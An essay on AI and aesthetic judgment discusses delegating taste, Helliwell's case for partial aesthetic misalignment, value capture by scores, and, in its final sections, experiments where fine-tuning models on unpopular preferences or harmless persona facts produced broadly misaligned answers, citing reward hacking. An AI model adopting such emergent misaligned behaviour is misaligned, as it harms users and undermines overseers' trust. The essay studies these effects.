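Choosing the hotel pictures is a good task to delegate under all three views. Hume would tell the owner to set aside her own fondness for seascapes and find a capable judge who can take up the guests' point of view. Under the acquaintance principle, she can act on a recommendation. Nguyen's argument gives her no reason to choose the pictures herself unless she would enjoy it, because she wants a pleasant lobby, and a picture can be pleasant whoever chose it. Indirect autonomy is enough, but she needs grounds for trusting the system, such as a trial in which guests compared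 its choices with a decorator's.

A user's own preferences may not be the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate, rather than its user's preferences. A system acting as a decorator would then have duties to the guests and staff, who have no say in approving its choices. If it served a thousand hotels, it might also have a duty not to hang the same thirty pictures in all of them.

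Hume writes, however, that we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, because of a similarity in temperament, so even the joint verdict of all the true judges would not settle which novel is someone's favourite. A model that had studied the owner's reading might predict that she would love *Middlemarch* more than anything she has read so far. Even if the prediction is right, the book isn't her favourite until she reads it. If she accepted the prediction without reading the book, she would learn something about herself but miss the pleasure that made the question worth asking.

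She can still let the system suggest what to read next. The risk is that she gradually ends up in Brandon's position. If the system picks every book, tells her in advance which passages are moving, and explains afterwards why she liked it, she will have done very little of the judging, even though she read everything herself. The same could happen to the theatre manager if she only looks at the poster features that the design system mentions in its explanation.

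### Helliwell's case for some misalignment

A machine that chooses well for people presumably has to know their taste. The philosopher Alice Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that it should not match that taste completely. Together with her interview on AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, the paper supports this reconstruction:

1. The alignment problem is the problem of ensuring that AI systems share human values.
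2. Proposed solutions aim at all human values, not only moral ones.
3. Aesthetic values are human values, so the problem includes them.
4. AI systems may come to differ from people about aesthetic value.
5. People often fail to recognise aesthetic value when it is new.
6. A system that fully matched people's taste would not produce work whose value they don't yet recognise.
7. We should therefore not want AI to align fully with human aesthetic values.

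On the first three steps, Helliwell argues that researchers talk about "human values" in general, and that an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world would reshape its art too. She does not claim that ugly pictures are as serious as a threat to human life.

She supports the fourth step with an example from computer vision. AI systems can rely more on texture when sorting images, while people rely more on shape. Such a system might notice that people love landscapes and conclude that they love green. She also imagines a system with a different threshold for boredom, which finds every tiny variation on a picture fresh and keeps producing what looks to us like the same picture. These are possibilities more than findings. Relying on texture to recognise a cat doesn't show that a system would value texture in a painting.

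History supports the fifth step. Van Gogh is the standard example, and a machine that perfectly matched the taste of his contemporaries would not have painted like him. But people have rightly dismissed many more painters than they have wrongly dismissed. Suppose that one unpopular picture in 10,000 would win admirers in fifty years. If a generator as productive as Botto's, at 70,000 pictures a week, were misaligned in the sense of ignoring popular taste, it would make about seven such pictures a week, but someone would still have to find them among the 69,993 that would stay unpopular.

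Helliwell's example of a possible new value is weirdness. Early AI images had extra fingers and faces with the features in the wrong places, and some artists deliberately pushed generators to make more. She finds these pictures interesting because the system fails in a way no human artist would. In *The Aesthetics of AI Art* (2025) she treats weirdness as a kind of norm violation, though she thinks norm violation alone doesn't set AI's weirdness apart. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, trained a generator to stop adding extra limbs. The two approaches suit different users, but a developer who removes every such fault from a general product also removes the material these artists worked with. The example also depends on human judgment, since it was artists who decided that the generators' mistakes were worth looking at.

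The podcast's hosts raised a harder objection to the sixth step. Innovative art may broaden people's understanding of something they already value, such as beauty. If so, a machine that painted like Van Gogh in 1885 would have matched people's values and departed only from their preferences at the time. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment methods tend to treat preferences as values, and that philosophers increasingly see this as a problem. Helliwell replies that a system could not detect values that people haven't discovered in themselves, but says she would concede the point if someone solved that problem.

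Her reply is convincing for systems that learn from ratings or choices, as nearly all those now in use do, but it is less convincing as a claim about values themselves. It still gives developers a good reason not to train every generator to match this year's preferences, whichever side is right about Van Gogh.

### Peterson's moderate alignment

Helliwell says her conclusion supports Martin Peterson's "moderate" view of alignment. As she explains it, Peterson thinks AI should align with some human values, but not with every human value or preference all the time. People can be bad judges of their own good. Many want to be rich, for example, but a system aimed at making them rich might do a lot of damage.

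The aesthetic case differs from that one because people who get the pictures they ask for mostly just miss something better, whereas getting the wealth they ask for could hurt them. Departing from their taste also does little harm, since they can take a bad picture off the wall. Art is therefore a sensible place to allow some misalignment, though we can't learn much from it about how far to depart from people's wishes when the stakes are high.

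Helliwell herself sets a limit with a thought experiment. Some restaurants serve meals in the dark so that diners pay more attention to the taste. An AI system that learned people value this might decide to heighten the effect by permanently damaging their eyesight. The idea is creative and might even change how people experience the world, but it is monstrous. Moderate alignment therefore requires a system with unusual taste and ordinary morals, and it isn't clear that developers can change one without affecting the other.

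### Arielli on whose taste to match

Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, raises a difficulty that comes before Helliwell's. Arielli argues that aesthetics has no single "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the reference answers a model is trained to reproduce. People differ, so one guest may find a photograph of an ocean sunset beautiful while another finds it kitsch. One person's taste also changes, and someone who has enjoyed ornate rooms for years may come to find them oppressive. Even what counts as "bad taste" depends on who is speaking, because people use the label partly to set themselves apart from other social groups.

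A system trained on average preferences will tend towards what Arielli calls "artificial kitsch", which pleases at first and soon becomes dull. Image generators produce this by default, and users have to work to avoid it. The bias can be strong. HPSv3 tends to score the conventional picture higher even when the prompt asked for an ugly one.

Arielli considers closer alignment as well as deliberate departure. Following the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that the body shapes perception, he suggests that a machine might need a body and a social life to share human sensitivity. But he also imagines machines with aesthetic goals of their own, making music as demanding as Schoenberg's or novels as dense as *Finnegans Wake*. If the results went beyond what people could follow, the machine could simplify them, much as a chess program can play below its full strength for a weaker opponent.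 (Pease and Colton would have given extra credit to software that invented its own standard.)

The comparison with chess fails because people can tell that a move no grandmaster understands was good if the program wins, but they have no such test for a symphony nobody can follow. Schoenberg's music was difficult, but trained listeners could report that it was worth the effort. Without such listeners, people could not distinguish beauty beyond their understanding from the pseudo-literary nonsense that GPT-5 rated so highly.

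Arielli's more modest suggestion is a setting that adjusts the music's complexity, along with help for listeners who want to learn to enjoy more difficult music. This fits Helliwell's argument better than a single compromise would. The hotel could choose the easy setting for its lobby, and the owner could try the difficult one at home.

### When people adopt the score

Human taste can also move towards the machine. Arielli notes that when AI selects much of what people see, their preferences may become more uniform. Nguyen's idea of value capture, which Guo and colleagues borrowed for their warning about polished AI pictures, describes one way this could happen. According to *The Message Hidden Within the Pattern*, once a simple measure replaces a rich value, people often adopt the measure as their own without noticing. The paper calls this a reverse alignment problem because people change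 to suit the machine.

Suppose the hotel's software gives every picture a "guest appeal" score. In the first year, the owner uses the scores to save time. By the third year, she is proud that the pictures in her corridors average 8.1. When a friend offers her a strange, dark etching that she would once have loved, she turns it down because it would lower the average.

A principal can complain about reward hacking, because the system's output drifts away from what she wants. In value capture, her wants drift towards the score instead, so she would be satisfied and approval rates would be high. The evidence that this happens with aesthetic scores is thin, because none of the experiments with writers and designers recorded people's aims before and after they used AI.

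Simple measures are also worth defending, partly for the reason Hume's key illustrates. Nobody else can check or dispute a rich value that exists only in the owner's head. If she rejects a decorator's proposal because it "lacks soul", he can do nothing with that, but he can check a complaint that guests can't read the room numbers against the wallpaper. Measures also let strangers compare their judgments and protect people from a powerful person's whims. Jordanous made a similar case for imperfect measures in computational creativity, provided everyone remembered that they were stand-ins.

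Hume thought Ariosto's poems pleased readers despite breaking the rules of good composition. But he added that if readers turned out to enjoy the supposed faults themselves, then they were not faults, and critics would have to give up the rule. By the same reasoning, if a hotel owner loves an etching that her software scores at only 3, the etching is evidence against the software. She can keep using the score as long as she is willing to let her response to a picture sometimes overrule it.

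### Training a model to like unpopular things

One experiment bears directly on whether developers can safely give a machine unusual taste. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that language models trained on a narrow set of bad examples give stereotypically "evil" responses in unrelated settings, an effect called emergent misalignment. Experts who were surveyed failed to predict this.

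Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that models already misaligned in this way tended to prefer music, art and atmospheres that most people dislike, whether they had been trained on false medical information, lies or reward hacking. He then tried the reverse, training a model on unpopular preferences. He selected some of these preferences and had Claude 4 Sonnet generate more. In each training example, a user asks an open question about taste and the model states an unpopular but harmless preference.

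After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, on average, to the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. A control version, trained to state popular preferences in the same contexts and with the same force, gave notably fewer misaligned answers. The effect persisted when the model expressed its unpopular preferences mildly and explained them at length, and it also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

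The control is the best part of the design because it rules out merely having opinions as the cause of the misalignment. But language models classified the preferences as unpopular, and Woodruff did not check this with people. The starting set also came from preferences that misaligned models had expressed, so the tastes tested already had some connection with misalignment and may behave differently from a random selection of unpopular tastes.

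Readers of the report also suggested that a model that has learned to say unpopular things might give some bad answers just because they are unpopular. One reader proposed a test using popular advice that Claude considers bad, such as "follow your passion". A model that had become contrary would reject the advice, while one that had become malicious would recommend it. Another reader asked what would happen if the training examples came from a doom metal forum, where loving funeral doom is normal. Someone else reported a similar effect from training on other crude but harmless material, which suggests that the effect may not be specific to taste.

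A plausible explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would talk like this and then plays that character in other conversations. Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes how Evans's team trained a model on 90 individually harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite composer, which together matched Adolf Hitler. These preferences did harm because the model inferred from them that the person was Hitler and began to identify as him.

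If that explanation is right, the result is a weak argument against unusual taste in itself. Woodruff trained his models to state preferences that people already know and reject, whereas Helliwell hopes for work whose value nobody has recognised yet. Woodruff also tested chatbots' statements, so the result may not apply to an image generator that favours murky colours. And a model can have excellent, popular taste and still be misaligned.

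The experiment does count against a careless version of moderate alignment. Helliwell's position works only if developers can loosen a system's aesthetic values while holding its moral values in place, and in these two models a change in stated taste also had effects outside aesthetics. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* helps explain why. Models can learn the narrow lesson alone, but the general one is more stable and easier to learn.

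There may be a fairly simple remedy. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* cites Anthropic's work on reward hacking, in which telling the model during training that the bad examples were bad could stop the behaviour from spreading. A developer could try something similar with taste by telling the model that it is playing a decent person who loves accordion polka remixes. Whether or not that works, anyone who gives a chatbot eccentric taste should repeat its safety tests afterwards, including those unrelated to art.
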